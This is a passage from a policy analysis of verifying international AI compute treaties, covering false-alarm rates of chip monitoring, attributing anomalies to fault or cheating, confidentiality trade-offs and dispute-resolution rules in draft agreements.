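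Requiring repeated signals reduces false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a check that monitors the electric current a chip draws. The check wrongly flagged 0.6% of short measurement windows during text generation and 0.1% when the chip was idle, but it raised an alarm only if at least three of five consecutive windows were flagged. If errors in different windows were independent, a 0.6% error rate would cause a false alarm in only about one in 470,000 sets of five windows. The real improvement is probably smaller because consecutive windows come from the same chip at nearly the same temperature. The check still detected all 188 episodes of hidden training counted in the test.

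Adding a different kind of check can help more. Suppose the verifier applies a second check, independent of the first, to each flagged cluster, and it wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. False alarms then fall from one a day to one every 100 days. But the verifier misses more violations, because two independent checks that each detect 90% of violations will both detect only 81%.

Checks are not independent if they rely on the same disputed assumption. Suppose the verifier assumes a chip performs 640 trillion operations per second, but it actually performs 320 trillion. One check compares the declared work with the chips' capacity, and another compares each job's running time with the expected time. Both will flag every honest cluster that uses the chip. If 200 of the 1,000 clusters use it, the verifier gets 200 false alarms every day, each confirmed by the second check.

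Underestimating the chip's speed is more dangerous than overestimating it, because both checks can then pass an owner who trains in secret, and their agreement would look like strong evidence of compliance. Filling the spare memory would be a better second check, because it does not depend on the chip's speed.

### Telling malfunction from cheating

An alarm may correctly report a discrepancy without showing who or what caused it. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in his draft of a verification system. A hash may fail to match because the owner cheated, because radiation flipped a bit, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if owners can always blame a malfunction, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a breach.

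Cankaya's design assumes that a country will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. An anomaly that the country can explain away costs it little, so the calculation needs another factor:

**chance of detection × chance of attribution × cost of being caught > expected gain**

Suppose a country would lose four times as much by being caught cheating as it hopes to gain. If there is a 90% chance of detection and detected incidents are always attributed to cheating, the expected loss is 3.6 times the gain, so the country has no incentive to cheat. If it can pass off 80% of detected incidents as faults, the expected loss falls to 0.72 times the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

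Cankaya would test the system before an agreement starts, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The parties would also agree on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice. He does not specify what those investigations would involve. A reader of his draft objected that a cheater could let its violations trigger alarms, keeping them within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier became used to dismissing them.

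In the example of 1,000 clusters, with an average of 365 false alarms a year, the total would fall between about 328 and 402 in 95% of years by chance alone. A country could add 37 real alarms to an average year and stay within that range. If the check detects half of the secret work, 37 alarms correspond to 74 days of secret training on one cluster. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, more than twice the draft treaty's cap. The verifier should therefore keep a tally for each cluster as well as a national total. Five alarms from one cluster in a year would be very unlikely to occur by chance, although a careful cheater could avoid this pattern by moving the work between clusters.

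If the evidence points to a violation, the verifier still has to establish whether the cloud provider, its customer or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they can reasonably be expected to notice them sooner than an international body. A government that promptly reported a company's secret training run could deny responsibility more credibly than one that stayed silent until inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues' draft presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the draft's limits is trying to create superintelligence, so the verifier would have to prove that the development took place but not the motive.

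### More assurance can expose more secrets

A verifier could settle many of these cases by looking more closely, but the owner may have good reasons to refuse. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, illustrates the problem with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to the article, both numbers were based on political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not on technical calculations.

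The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

According to the article, AI makes this conflict worse. To check a training run, a verifier may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and used, and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which data centres serve its armed forces, and how a leading company trains its models. If the parties hide these details, they leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better analysis software helps detect violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. Even a series of short compliance reports might reveal how fast a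 company runs experiments, and a rival could reanalyse stored reports years later with better tools.

The article therefore proposes "filterability" as a design requirement. The inspected party should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, and the system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. According to the article, no one has yet shown that this can work against a hostile state.

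Supporters of confidential computation reply that inspectors need only an answer, not the underlying data. Arms-control researchers built a device called CIVET that uses simple, inspectable hardware to analyse radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a yes or no. Cankaya's auditing room would do the same for AI workloads. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, possibly on neutral ground, where privacy-preserving software could check secret data. They consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but expect that to change within about five years if governments make a serious effort.

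Governments have disclosed sensitive information before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union also shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, though weaker earlier ones had missed serious violations.

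These replies are more convincing for routine checks than for disputes. A bare "no" from a sealed room is unlikely to persuade a government that believes it has complied, and that government may have to reveal secrets to clear itself. Cankaya suggests that in a dispute the room could release only the hashes of the offending data. Both sides would then know which records were at issue, but other countries still could not judge what the records contained.

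Confidential computation also requires the parties to agree on what to compute. A sealed computer can compare a cluster's declared work with its capacity, but if the parties give it the wrong chip speed, its answer will be wrong.

### Rules for cases that remain open

Koopmanschap and Barten treat dispute resolution as a separate part of an agreement and leave it out of their technical analysis. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, demand a more intrusive check, order a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty.

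Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even five days may be too long under a low cap, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days. The parties therefore need a rule for what happens to the chips while they wait for clarification.

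If the parties dispute a chip's speed, they can count the chip at the upper bound of its possible speed, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. A rival could abuse this rule by raising new doubts about every chip or refusing to accept the test results, and an owner could abuse it by arguing for a bound that it knows is too low. The rule does not help if the dispute is about what the chips computed.

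For those cases, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off if the Coalition Technical Body finds that it cannot verify their use well enough. Inspectors would then continuously confirm that the chips stay off. This again puts the burden on the owner, even if the verifier's methods are at fault. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a shutdown could be very harmful, since AI systems may support critical services. A rival could raise doubts just when the other country most needs its computers. However, the United States and China could each veto a decision by the Body to switch off their own chips, so the rule might bind only countries without a veto.

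To request a challenge inspection, the accuser must first present credible information. The inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the request, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. The searches would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but not to delete data. An accuser might also use the inspection to look for commercial or military secrets. The draft limits each country to 20 such inspections a year, so countries could not routinely use them to resolve 365 false alarms.

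The veto is again the weakest point. An inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's own Executive Council vote to stop it. A compute agreement could adopt that principle, but its Council would have only two members, so other countries or an independent panel would have to decide.

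Referring the case to a technical body spreads the burden more evenly, because both sides submit evidence and the experts can request more. Under the draft, the Council could ask the Technical Body to compile documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. An owner could use the procedure to stall, and either power could pressure the experts, whose Director-General the Council can dismiss at will. The experts may also favour caution over accuracy, as the American panel did when it recommended only half of the seismic correction for Soviet tests.

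The parties could combine these rules, for example by counting a disputed chip at its upper bound immediately, giving the technical body a fixed deadline, and switching off only clusters large enough to exceed the cap before that deadline. The accuser could pay compensation if its complaint proved unfounded, which would discourage weak complaints but also some justified ones.

A false alarm that nobody can explain could lead to a military strike on an honest country's data centre. The draft allows a country with credible evidence of a prohibited project to sabotage or attack the hardware as a last resort, and the Council would review the action only afterwards.

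### Revising the definitions

Some disputes arise because an agreed definition no longer fits the technology. A limit on communication links may stop working when developers learn to train while communicating less, and a power detector may fail when new software changes how chips draw electricity. The parties should record the assumption behind each agreed number, so they know which ones to review when a training method changes.

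The draft provides two sources of early warning. The Technical Body could test models trained within the permitted limits to see how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. It would also keep a list of approved training techniques, and a developer would have to get any new method approved before using it in a run above 10^22 FLOP. Smaller runs would be exempt, so researchers could still discover a more efficient method without the Body's knowledge.

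The Council members' veto also covers new technical definitions. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement. But if training methods kept improving at the rate cited earlier, by the first review a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Distributed training could make evasion easier, and the draft would also restrict research into it.

A revised definition also needs a starting date and a transition period. Otherwise, an owner whose cluster was legal could suddenly be in breach without having changed anything. The verifier should judge older records by the definition in force when the owner made them, and recalibrate its alarms before applying the new one.

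Under the draft, the old definition stays in force if the Council cannot agree, which favours a country that benefits from a loophole. The parties could instead make the thresholds fall each year unless both powers voted to keep them. That would remove the incentive to block a revision, but it would let a country that wanted stricter limits get them by refusing to vote.
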